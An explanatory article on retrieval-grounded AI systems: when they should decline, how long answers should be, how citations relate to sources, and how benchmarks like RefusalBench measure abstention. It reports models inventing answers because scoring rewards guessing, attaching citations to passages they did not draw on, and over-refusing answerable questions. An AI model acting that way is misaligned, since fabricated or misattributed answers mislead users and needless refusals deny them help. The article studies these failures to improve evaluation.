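# When systems that answer from retrieved documents should decline, how long their answers should be, and how they should cite

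## How a retrieval-grounded answer is made, and the ways it fails

A retrieval-grounded system answers a question in two stages. It first searches a collection of documents, or the web, for relevant passages. A language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, then writes an answer from those passages. Chat assistants that search the web work this way, as do help desks that companies build on their own manuals. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

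Systems use retrieval because a model's knowledge is limited to what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, mentions a client's files and yesterday's news as information that no amount of earlier training can supply. The designer must still decide whether the system should answer, how long the answer should be, and how to link each statement to a source. These decisions depend on one another because of how the answer is produced.

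### From the question to the citation marks

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into pieces and indexes them. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the documentation for a service that searches a customer's own files, gives a default length of 800 tokens per piece (a token is a word or part of one), with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours, so most of the text appears twice. Fixed-length pieces can end mid-thought, with a rule in one piece and its exception in the next, and the overlap guards against this.

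When a question arrives, the model in many products first decides whether to search. Google and OpenAI both describe web search as a tool that the model may or may not use. If it doesn't search, its answer rests entirely on training. Before a search, the system often rewrites the question. In OpenAI's example, a polite request to know the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height". A bad rewrite is hard to notice because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the only symptom is a weaker answer, which doesn't show where the process went wrong.

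Keyword search looks for passages that share terms with the question, while semantic search looks for passages with a similar meaning. Semantic search converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compares the lists. OpenAI illustrates the difference with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on keyword overlap and 65% on similarity of meaning. A sentence about eating a moon cake scores 40% on keyword overlap and 28% on meaning. Keyword search is still safer for product codes and proper names, so many systems run both searches and merge the rankings.

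This first search returns many candidates. A slower program, the reranker, often puts them in a better order, and the system discards those at the bottom. OpenAI's file search tool passes at most 20 pieces to the model by default. An operator can also set a minimum score, at the risk of losing passages that would have helped. Discarding passages is reasonable because long inputs cost more money and models use them less well, but the model then writes its answer without seeing what was discarded.

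The surviving passages go into the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the question and some instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping each passage's source, address and date beside it, because later steps need them to produce a link. For example, the prompt that Khan and Bhuyan (2026) wrote for their experiments in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* tells the model to answer only from the numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" when the passages fall short. They also capped each answer at 300 tokens, so their setup specifies when the system should decline, how long its answers can be, and how it should cite.

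The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the retrieved passages and instructions influence every token. But nothing in this process guarantees that the model will follow an instruction to use only the passages.

Some systems write citation marks along with the sentences, and others add them afterwards. In Google's documentation, a citation is a record containing a web address, a page title and two character positions that mark the start and end of the answer text it covers. In Google's example, about the 2024 European football championship, the first sentence gives the winner (Spain), the losing finalist (England) and the score (2-1) under a single link to Al Jazeera, so a reader who clicks has three claims to look for on one page. OpenAI requires developers to show citations as prominent, clickable links. It also offers a separate list of every page the model consulted, which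 is often longer than the list of citations.

A bad answer may result from a fault in the search or in the writing. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) score separately whether the system found the right documents and whether the answer is based on them. The user sees neither score and cannot tell from a wrong answer whether the right passage never reached the model or reached it and had no effect.

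### Passages and training memory

The model draws on both the retrieved passages and what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues called the document index "non-parametric memory" and the knowledge stored in the model "parametric memory", after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They considered the mixture a strength because their system could sometimes answer correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. But it also makes it harder for a reader to tell where a statement came from.

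A model can switch between retrieved text and what it learned in training within a few words. Lewis and colleagues' system wrote a quiz clue that named two Hemingway novels. The retrieved documents influenced the start of each title, but their influence levelled out after the first token, apparently because the model could finish a title like *The Sun Also Rises* without them.

When a retrieved passage contradicts what a model learned in training, models often ignore the passage, as Augenstein (2026) warns in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. A careful reader can catch this by comparing the answer with the passage. It is harder to tell where the answer came from when the two sources agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "What is the capital of Germany?"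 One of the passages gives the answer, and the model writes "Berlin" and cites that passage. The model may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have had the answer already and then found a passage to match. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which happened.

Khan and Bhuyan show how loosely a citation can be connected to the source of an answer. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman television episode unrelated to the film, and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the television episode, although the article about Ledger was still among the passages. A citation is faithful if it leads to the source the model drew on, and establishing that takes experiments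 like this one.

### Correct, supported, traceable

A reader may want each claim in a cited answer to be correct, supported and traceable. A claim is correct if it is true, supported if a named passage or page backs it up, and traceable if it leads to a page the reader can open. A claim can have any one of these properties without the others.

Support has the most careful definition. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) counts a sentence as supported by a source P if an ordinary hearer would agree with the statement "According to P, [sentence]". In the paper's example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, in November 1968. The paragraph supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though it doesn't state his age. The test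 deliberately leaves aside whether the source is right. If a museum stopped opening on Mondays last year but never updated its website, an answer that gives Monday opening hours and links to the website is supported and traceable, but wrong.

A claim can also be correct without being supported by its citation. Wallat and colleagues imagine an answer that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a passage about the city's nightlife, which doesn't contain that fact.

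Traceability also fails in more mundane ways. An answer that begins "According to the World Health Organization" names an authority but may not give the reader a source to open. For this reason, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, treats naming an authority and exposing a source as separate features. Even when an answer includes a link, the page may have disappeared or be behind a paywall. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) therefore checks whether a link opens before checking whether the page is on the right topic. Neither check establishes that the page supports the claim.

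Readers care most about whether an answer is correct, but correctness is the property they are least able to judge. Support and traceability matter because they help readers check the answer against its sources.

### A question the handbook does not settle

An invented case brings these pieces together. A company lets its staff put questions to its employee handbook, and someone asks, "How many days of parental leave do contractors get?" The search returns three passages, as invented as the company:

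- Passage A: "Employees with at least twelve months of service receive 60 working days of paid parental leave."
- Passage B: "Contractors follow the same rules as employees on workplace safety, data protection and conduct. Their individual agreements cover all other terms."
- Passage C: "Send requests for parental leave to the People team at least eight weeks before the leave begins."

None of this answers the question, because contractors might get 60 days, none, or whatever each negotiated. (Questions can also be unanswerable for other reasons, such as a false premise.) Here are four responses a system might give.

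An honest decline would read, "The passages found in the handbook do not give a parental leave figure for contractors. Their individual agreements cover terms of this kind (B)." Researchers call this abstention. The reader can check the second sentence against passage B in a few seconds and knows which document to ask for next. The response also describes only the passages found, and none of the three supports the much stronger claim that contractors have no parental leave. Even this response may hide a failure. If the agreements were in the collection but the search ranked them too low, the user has missed an answer that existed.

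The system can make up a number, as in "Contractors get 30 days of parental leave." The reply is short, clear and the kind the user hoped for. Nothing in it shows that the number is invented, so the user can check it only by reading the handbook, which they were trying to avoid.

A model can also answer from training memory and attach an irrelevant citation, as in "None. Independent contractors do not qualify for paid parental leave (C)." The model was trained on many general statements about contractors, and this one may even be correct for this company, but passage C is about where to send requests. Opening the citation reveals the problem almost at once. A reader who doesn't open it will probably trust this answer more than the bare number, even though it is no better supported.

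A long answer might read, "Employees with at least twelve months of service receive 60 working days of paid parental leave (A). Contractors follow the same rules as employees on workplace safety, data protection and conduct (B), and their individual agreements cover all other terms (B). Requests for parental leave go to the People team at least eight weeks before the leave begins (C)." Every claim is supported and every citation leads to the right passage, so a claim-by-claim check would find nothing wrong. But the answer doesn't include the number of days contractors get, or any statement that this number is missing. A hurried reader sees "60 working days", then "the same rules as employees", and concludes that contractors get 60 days, which the handbook does not state. This is probably the hardest of the four responses to catch, and a real system might spread it over several paragraphs.

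The designer's decisions about declining, length and citation affect one another in this case. If the system may never decline, it has to replace the missing figure with something, likely an invented number or a collection of related facts. If every sentence must carry a citation, a model without a suitable passage may cite an unsuitable one or drop the sentence. Dropping it shortens the answer, and if it was the only sentence on the point, the system has in effect declined without telling the reader. A generous length limit gives the reader more citations to check, but none of them will show that the figure is missing, because a citation can only lead to text that exists.

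### Single searches and research agents

The handbook system searches once and then writes, while a research agent searches many times, reads the results and often writes a long report. Tang and colleagues distinguish the two designs by who controls the next step rather than by the number of searches, since a designer can build a fixed loop into an ordinary pipeline. In a fixed pipeline the designer sets the sequence in advance, whereas in an agent the model chooses each step, including when to stop, based on what it has found so far.

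*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces such an agent to three actions: searching, which returns titles, addresses and short extracts; fetching a whole page; and stopping. It also distinguishes deep search, which is finding a single scarce fact, from deep research, where the difficulty is reconciling many sources and organising them into a report.

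Large agent systems also divide the work. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and sends out subagents to search in parallel. The subagents return condensed findings, and the lead agent decides whether to request more. Anthropic's instructions suggest one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research. Once the report is complete, a separate agent adds the citations.

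An agent has an advantage on the handbook question because, after retrieving passage B, it can look for the contractors' agreements. It may then find a well-supported answer to a question it should otherwise have declined. But the information goes through more steps between the source page and the final sentence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes systems in which the writer of the report may draw on a planner's text, usually without citations, or on a short note from a subagent. Suppose a subagent condenses passage B to "contractors follow the same rules as employees" and leaves out the list of subjects. The writer combines this with passage A, reports 60 days of leave for contractors, and cites both passages. The reader can open both links and find passages that look relevant, but never sees the note that contains the mistake.

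## Deciding when an answer is worth giving

Whether a system should answer the contractor's question depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. A simple scoring rule combines the two. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points, where c stands for the harm. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, so it is better than declining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

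If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% at c = 3 and to 90% at c = 9. At c = 0 it is zero, so any guess is worth making.

The rule comes from older work on classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. C. K. Chow wrote about character recognition in 1957 and about the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and papers on classifiers that can refuse to choose, such as *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025), still cite him. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule this way: if an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a smaller penalty, the classifier should reject whenever its likeliest category has a probability no higher than 1 minus the rejection penalty. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, it needs a probability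 above 80% to answer, which is the same threshold as c = 4 in points. A system only has to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of 88% and 96%, which lead to the same decision.

Chow's rule is hard to apply because it assumes full knowledge of the probabilities, which real problems seldom offer. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites evidence that the rule does poorly when the probability estimates are far off. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, with a model that answered factual questions from memory. They trained a separate component to release only the answers that were likely enough to be right. It helped on one set of questions, but on another it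 scored worse than declining every question would have.

Which of two systems is better can also depend on the penalty. Suppose both are tested on the same 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 80 right. System B declines 30 and gets 65 of the other 70 right.

| Penalty c | Threshold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 65 |
| 1 | 50% | 80 − 20 = 60 | 65 − 5 = 60 |
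| 3 | 75% | 80 − 60 = 20 | 65 − 15 = 50 |
| 9 | 90% | 80 − 180 = −100 | 65 − 45 = 20 |

A and B tie at c = 1 because A has 15 more right answers than B and 15 more wrong ones. If they do equally well on the 70 questions that both answer, A gets half of the other 30 right, so answering those 30 adds nothing to its score at c = 1. At c = 9, A would score higher by declining every question. Anyone who calls either system better is therefore assuming a value of c, whether or not they state it.

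### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the field has mostly graded its models at c = 0. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can only help. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a ten-point scale that could score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so models keep guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a wrong guess still loses no points when the search finds nothing useful.

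*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, compares two real systems much like A and B. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the time, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model is two points more accurate, but at c = 1 it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores −4. Declining every question would have scored 0, better than either model.

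Kalai and colleagues propose adding error penalties to the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, so that the model can judge when a guess is worthwhile. (Their 2025 text gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports a test of this. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions under the ordinary prompt, but only 1.5% when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Evidently, the model could produce an answer to nearly every question and had been withholding most of the wrong ones.

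The same paper shows that judging a system by accuracy alone can lead developers to reject a useful safeguard. In its test, the system put each question to a model twice and declined to answer when the two answers disagreed. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score at c = 1 from 0.43 to 0.52.

Stating the penalty may not be enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still typically declined less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. In the 2026 experiment, by contrast, models declined more as the stated penalty rose. The difference in questions may explain part of the gap, since the 2025 study used mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, while the 2026 experiment used obscure facts. But the models in the 2026 experiment were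 overconfident too, and at c = 3 and c = 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard.

Mohamadi and colleagues then applied the penalty during training, where it had a much larger effect. A small model trained on logic puzzles at c = 1 learned to decline about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. At c = 20 it learned to decline everything. These results support the claim that scoring shapes behaviour, but they suggest that a penalty in the prompt comes too late to undo what training has rewarded.

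Guessing has other causes too. Alongside the incentive argument, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid false output on every possible input, and evidence that the people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI replies that false output isn't inevitable, because a model can always decline. It can, but a model that declined often enough never to be wrong might not be much use.

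### A test of three commercial products

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied penalty scoring to commercial retrieval products. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products they tested. They disclose this and have released their logs and the judges' votes.

The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions, collected one web document for each, and loaded the same 1,000 documents into products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. Each product answered every question three times. Three judge models from different companies graded the answers without seeing the products' names, and all three agreed 98.9% of the time. The main score used c = 4, a threshold of 80%, but the researchers did not tell the products about it.

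For 18 of the questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer. These questions stayed in the test as "canaries". Since nothing in the collection could support an answer, a product that gave one must have relied on memory from its training or guessed. Any answer to a canary, even a right one, received the full penalty.

| Product | Right | Declined | Right when it answered | Canaries answered | Score at c = 4 |
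|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.862 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.793 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

The products were almost equally reliable when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they answered. Gemini had the highest accuracy and came second on the penalty score, where the gap between it and CustomGPT.ai is small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai differed by only one question in 18 on the canaries, which could also be chance. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 canary trials, far more often than the other two, and sampling error can't plausibly explain that gap. The Gemini product ran a Flash model with minimal reasoning, so the result may not hold for Google's Pro models.

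CustomGPT.ai declined 289 times on questions whose answers were in the collection, about a tenth of all such trials. In 258 of these cases, its search had returned no citations. The paper counts these as correct abstentions, which is reasonable given what the model had to work with, but the user still didn't get an answer that one of the documents contained.

Declining when the search finds nothing would also have prevented very few errors. Of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers outside the canaries, 98% cited sources, and all of Gemini's had retrieved text attached. The systems usually erred by answering from passages that did not settle the question.

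### Documents only, or memory as well?

The canary scoring depends on which policy the designer chooses. Under a documents-only policy, the system may answer only what its documents support, so a right answer from memory is a breach. The same answer is a success under a combined policy, which also allows the system to use what the model learned in training. If the documents lack a fact that the model reliably knows, declining is correct under the first policy and over-cautious under the second.

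The difference is large enough to reorder the products. Of Gemini's 53 canary answers, 33 were factually right, as were 6 of OpenAI's 12 and 6 of CustomGPT.ai's 9. Giving those answers their point back, instead of the penalty, produces these scores:

| Product | c = 1, documents only | c = 1, memory allowed | c = 9, documents only | c = 9, memory allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
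| Google Gemini | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.588 | 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.645 | 0.665 |

Do Rosario and colleagues report that, under the documents-only rule, OpenAI leads at every penalty they tried and Gemini falls to last place at c = 9. When systems may also answer from memory, Gemini leads at c = 1 and is second at c = 9, while CustomGPT.ai is last at both. The researchers' conflict of interest matters most here, because their own product, CustomGPT.ai, places second only under the documents-only rule.

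The rule is still defensible. The OpenAI and Gemini products had instructions to rely on the documents, with wording for a refusal, but Gemini answered nearly every canary. CustomGPT.ai's product never received the refusal wording, yet it declined most often. Gemini did poorly on the canaries even if answering from memory is allowed. It gave 33 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so answering beats declining only when c is below 1.65. At the 80% threshold, it should have declined most of the canaries under either policy, though 18 questions are a small basis for a general estimate.

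The choice of policy should depend on whether the documents themselves determine the correct answer. A company's handbook and contracts determine its leave policy, and a model's general knowledge of employment cannot override them. On private collections like this, Do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines would invent answers, though they did not test such a collection. Refusing to give the boiling point of ethanol because the uploaded documents omit it, however, would help nobody. A combined policy suits questions like that, provided the reader can see which statements came from the documents. Whichever policy a designer picks, an evaluation should count unsupported answers separately from false ones, since a single total hides which kind a system produces.

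### What a refusal costs

The scoring rule gives declining zero points, which makes sense only if a refusal leaves the user no better or worse off. An employee who is refused an answer might ask the People team and get the correct figure, or ask a stranger on a forum and get a worse answer than the system would have given. If what happens after a refusal is worth v points, the threshold becomes (c + v)/(1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 87.5% if the alternative is worth half a point and 50% if it is worth −1.

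Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, raises a commercial version of this worry in an essay on OpenAI's argument. He writes that users want confident answers and that working out whether an answer is safe to give takes extra computation. *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, a news item about the essay, reports his view that users would soon leave a chatbot that declined 30% of questions. This is a prediction about consumers, not a measurement, and a hospital or a law firm may well prefer a system like B. But the concern is real, because a careful system can't protect people who don't use it.

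A refusal can also mislead. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who worked with an AI system that sometimes withheld its predictions. Withholding reduced the harm from trusting bad predictions, but the clinicians also missed more conditions. Perhaps some of them took a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A contractor using the handbook system could similarly read "no figure found" as "no leave", so the wording of a refusal matters. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people looked for animals in photographs from wildlife cameras, and their accuracy depended on how the system told them it was leaving the decision to them.

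One reason to decline is that a reader who doesn't know the answer usually can't tell a false one from a true one. After a refusal, they at least know that they still need to look. The system can also pass a refused question on automatically. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged their puzzle-solving models from most to least cautious and sent each refused puzzle to the next model. This got 88.1% of the puzzles right with an average of 2.2 attempts. A company could send refused questions to a member of staff in the same way.

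Some readers can judge a doubtful answer for themselves. An experienced payroll manager may get a useful lead from a guess about contractors' leave that is marked as uncertain, whereas a new contractor may believe it. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2026 version, think it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers from users who ignore warnings, but a public system rarely has enough information to tell these readers apart. I think the default should be to withhold a guess when it falls below the threshold and the reader can't check it, though a bare "I don't know" is seldom the best way to do that.

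### Between answering and refusing

A partial answer states what the evidence establishes and what is missing, as the honest reply to the contractor did. It should state the gap first, so that the reader doesn't miss it among related facts. An answer can also be partial by being less precise. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the exact date is 30% likely to be right and the season 80%, only the season passes the threshold at c = 3. Whether the season is useful depends on why the user needed the date.

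A labelled answer from memory might read, "The handbook passages do not settle this. Companies often exclude contractors from paid leave, but your agreement may differ." If the reader takes the label seriously, an error does less harm, so the system can answer when it is less sure. Labels work best for public facts that the reader can look up elsewhere. If users expect the company's official position, they may repeat even a well-labelled guess in an email as policy.

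A clarifying question helps when the doubt lies in the user's request. Kalai and colleagues imagine someone who asks about phones but means landlines, where a short question would prevent an irrelevant answer. OpenAI's published rules for its models also rank asking for clarification above giving confident information that may be wrong. But a question can't supply a missing document. Asking the contractor which agreement they signed is worthwhile only if the system can then retrieve it. Otherwise the contractor has to answer another question and still gets a refusal.

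The system can also show the passages it found without writing an answer. This adds no invented claims, and it suits a lawyer who would read the source anyway. It is slower for everyone else, and it helps little when the search has found the wrong passages. A hurried reader can also misread the passages.

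## Testing whether a system declines when it should

To test whether a system declines when it should, an evaluator needs questions that the system's documents can't answer, similar questions that they can answer, and a rule for telling a decline from an answer.

SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 set of reading questions in which some passages lack the answer, made this kind of test popular, according to *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reprints one of its unanswerable questions. The passage, about a Scottish election, reports that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" A small model replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." By the test's standard it should have refused, although a reader could take the reply as a fair correction. In 2024 the RGB benchmark applied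 the idea to retrieval with a test called "negative rejection", in which the model receives only passages without the answer and should decline.

### Choosing the kinds of question

Documents can fail to answer a question in several ways. These examples use the invented employee handbook.

| Kind | Question | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer absent | How many days of parental leave do contractors get? | State that the passages give no figure |
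| False premise | Why did the company end its sabbatical scheme? (The handbook states that it never had one.) | Correct the premise and cite the passage |
| Underspecified | How much leave do I get? | Ask which kind of leave, and whether the person is an employee |
| Contradictory sources | How many days do employees get? (One page gives 60, another 45.) | Report both figures |
| Outdated sources | How many days do employees get this year? (The newest page is three years old.) | Give the old figure with its date, and warn that it may have changed |

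A plain "I don't know" is the right response only when the answer is missing from the documents. A test that accepts only that reply penalises a system for asking a sensible question or correcting a mistake. The mix of test questions should reflect what the system's users ask and the state of its documents.

Ready-made collections of questions are a poor test of whether a system declines when the answer is missing from a company's files. The largest, AbstentionBench, has over 35,000 questions from roughly 20 datasets, according to *MuninAI* (2026), but these questions have no answer at all, because they are too vague, rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows.

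Models seem to miss false premises that they can use to reach an answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added unsupported premises to arithmetic problems. Some supplied a price ("Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3"), and others a useless fact, such as a birthplace. In one example, the model pointed out that the problem contained no financial information when it was given the birthplace, but did the calculation when it was given the price. The paper concedes that going along with what someone tells you is normal in conversation, so the fairest test questions have premises that the documents contradict.

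### Building the questions

The quickest way to test this is to take an answerable question and delete the passages that answer it. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) did this with 54 questions in *LIT-RAGBench*, creating an unanswerable version of each. They invented the companies, products and people so that no model could answer from memory. They also edited a few passages to contradict each other or break off too early.

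Deletion fails if the answer also appears elsewhere. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured how often this happens, using conversations whose dataset marks the documents containing each answer. A common shortcut is to call the evidence insufficient whenever a search finds none of the marked documents. A judge model (a language model that labels or scores responses) found the answer in 28% of these supposedly insufficient sets of search results with the weakest of four search methods, and in 72% with the strongest. Often the answer was in a near-copy, in a neighbouring piece of the same page, or in a document that the dataset listed as irrelevant.

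Generosity alone doesn't explain the judge's ratings, because for three of the search methods, a small model given these passages answered 62% to 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% without any documents. The shortcut would mark all of those correct answers as errors. It also distorts comparisons between systems, because its labels are least reliable for the system with the best search. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend reading and labelling what each search returned.

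Asking about facts newer than the documents avoids the problem of leftover copies. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, use Minecraft features that the game's wiki first described after the date of their document collection. A model whose training ended before then can't know these facts either. But such questions expire as developers train new models, and they require a subject with dated documentation. Words like "new" or "recently" can also reveal that a question is about a newer fact, so Thakur and colleagues dropped questions that contained them.

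Whichever method evaluators use, they should pair unanswerable questions with answerable ones, since otherwise a system could get a perfect score by declining everything. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) used 110 false-premise questions and 150 answerable ones to test a model that runs on the user's device. The model made up answers to 69.1% of the false-premise questions but refused only 0.7% of the answerable ones, so its failure was specific to false premises. The paired questions should be similar in topic and wording, or a model may recognise the unanswerable ones by their style. Deletion does this best because the question stays exactly the same.

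For a company testing its own collection, deleting the text that answers a question is probably the best way to start, provided someone checks that the remaining text doesn't also answer it. But deletion only creates cases where the answer is missing. To test how the system handles contradictions and false premises, the evaluator has to alter the evidence or the question.

### RefusalBench

Muhamed and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, made such alterations on a large scale. They started from questions that leading models could already answer, so that a later failure would come from the alteration. They then compiled 176 instructions for damaging the question or the passages, about ten for each combination of six kinds of flaw and three intensities. The six kinds are:

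- **Ambiguity:** a "bat" could be an animal or a piece of sports equipment.
- **Contradiction:** revenue is both $10 million and $12 million.
- **Missing information:** the question is about the chief executive, whom the passages never name.
- **False premise:** the question is about a "Mars division" that the company does not have.
- **Wrong level of detail:** the question asks for an average salary, but the passages give two salaries out of fifty.
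- **Opinion:** the question is which painting is more beautiful, and the passages give only their dimensions.

At low intensity the flaw is slight and the model should still answer. At medium and high intensity it should refuse.

Four language models carried out the instructions, and the same four checked the results. Muhamed and colleagues kept an item only if all four approved it. This was sensible, because on single-passage items the models approved 91.0% of their own work and 82.1% of each other's. The two finished sets contain 1,600 questions with one source passage each and 1,506 questions with ten passages each. A human expert checked 180 items from each set and accepted 93.1% and 88.3%, respectively.

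The study tested over 30 model variants. Its main measure, refusal accuracy, is the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses for the right reason. With one source passage, the best score was 73.0%, by Claude Sonnet 4. With ten passages, the best score was 47.4%, by DeepSeek-R1, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%.

Refusal accuracy depends on giving the right reason for refusing, so a model can score below 50% even if it refuses most of the flawed questions. GPT-4o refused 92.6% of all questions in the ten-passage set, including many it should have answered, but its refusal accuracy was only 39.9% because it often gave the wrong reason. Detecting a flaw and naming it are separate skills: in the single-passage set, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but when it correctly refused, it named the right flaw only 54.1% of the time. Models tended to label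 every flaw "missing information". They scored 76% to 98% on flaws that really were of that kind, but none scored above 31.1% on flaws involving the wrong level of detail.

Naming the flaw is useful if the system acts on it, for example by asking a question when the request is ambiguous. But the scoring of reasons partly depends on a convention. The prompt defined a false premise as one that the passages contradict or merely fail to support, which overlaps with missing information. It gave an order of precedence for such cases, so a model could lose the point for a reasonable explanation that didn't follow that order.

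Models that missed few flaws tended to refuse too much. GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions it should have answered. The o4-mini model refused 17.8% of them, but it answered 21.5% of the questions it should have refused. The false refusals come from questions with slight flaws, so the same models may refuse less often when nothing is wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

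Larger models were not consistently better at refusing, and giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training made more difference. In the OLMo 2 family, models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers refused more accurately than models trained only on example answers. At one size they were 3.4 times as accurate, though even the largest model reached only 19.3%.

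### Measures for 1,000 questions

Suppose an evaluator tests a system on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, with these results. (A premise denial is an unsupported claim that something in the question is false or does not exist.)

| Questions | Right answers | Wrong or made-up answers | Premise denials | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 answerable | 560 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 300 unanswerable | 0 | 80 | 50 | 170 |

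The usual measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention rate: unanswerable questions that the system declines | 170 / 300 | 56.7% |
| Answer rate on answerable questions | 630 / 700 | 90.0% |
| Over-abstention rate: answerable questions that the system declines | 70 / 700 | 10.0% |
| Accuracy among answered questions, answerable only | 560 / 630 | 88.9% |
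| Accuracy among answered questions, all 1,000 | 560 / 760 | 73.7% |
| Justified share of declines | 170 / 240 | 70.8% |

A seller could advertise either 88.9% or 73.7% as the system's accuracy when it answers. The lower figure includes the 130 made-up answers and premise denials, which users would also see.

All of these figures describe the system at one level of caution. If the system attaches a confidence score to each answer and declines below a cut-off, the evaluator can move the cut-off and plot the error rate among answers against the share of questions answered. The example system's answer rate of 76% and error rate of 26.3% give one point on this curve. If it answered every question, it could get at most 630 right, so its error rate would be at least 37%. If it answered only the 400 questions with the highest confidence scores and got 380 right, its error rate would be 5%. A flat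 curve would mean the confidence score is useless, because declining more often would not reduce the error rate. When the curves of two systems cross, the better choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

### How rare unanswerable questions change the picture

In the test, 30% of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose 5% of real users' questions are. Out of 1,000 real questions, the system would decline about 28 of the 50 unanswerable ones and 95 of the 950 answerable ones. Only 23% of its declines would be justified, compared with 71% in the test, although the system has not changed.

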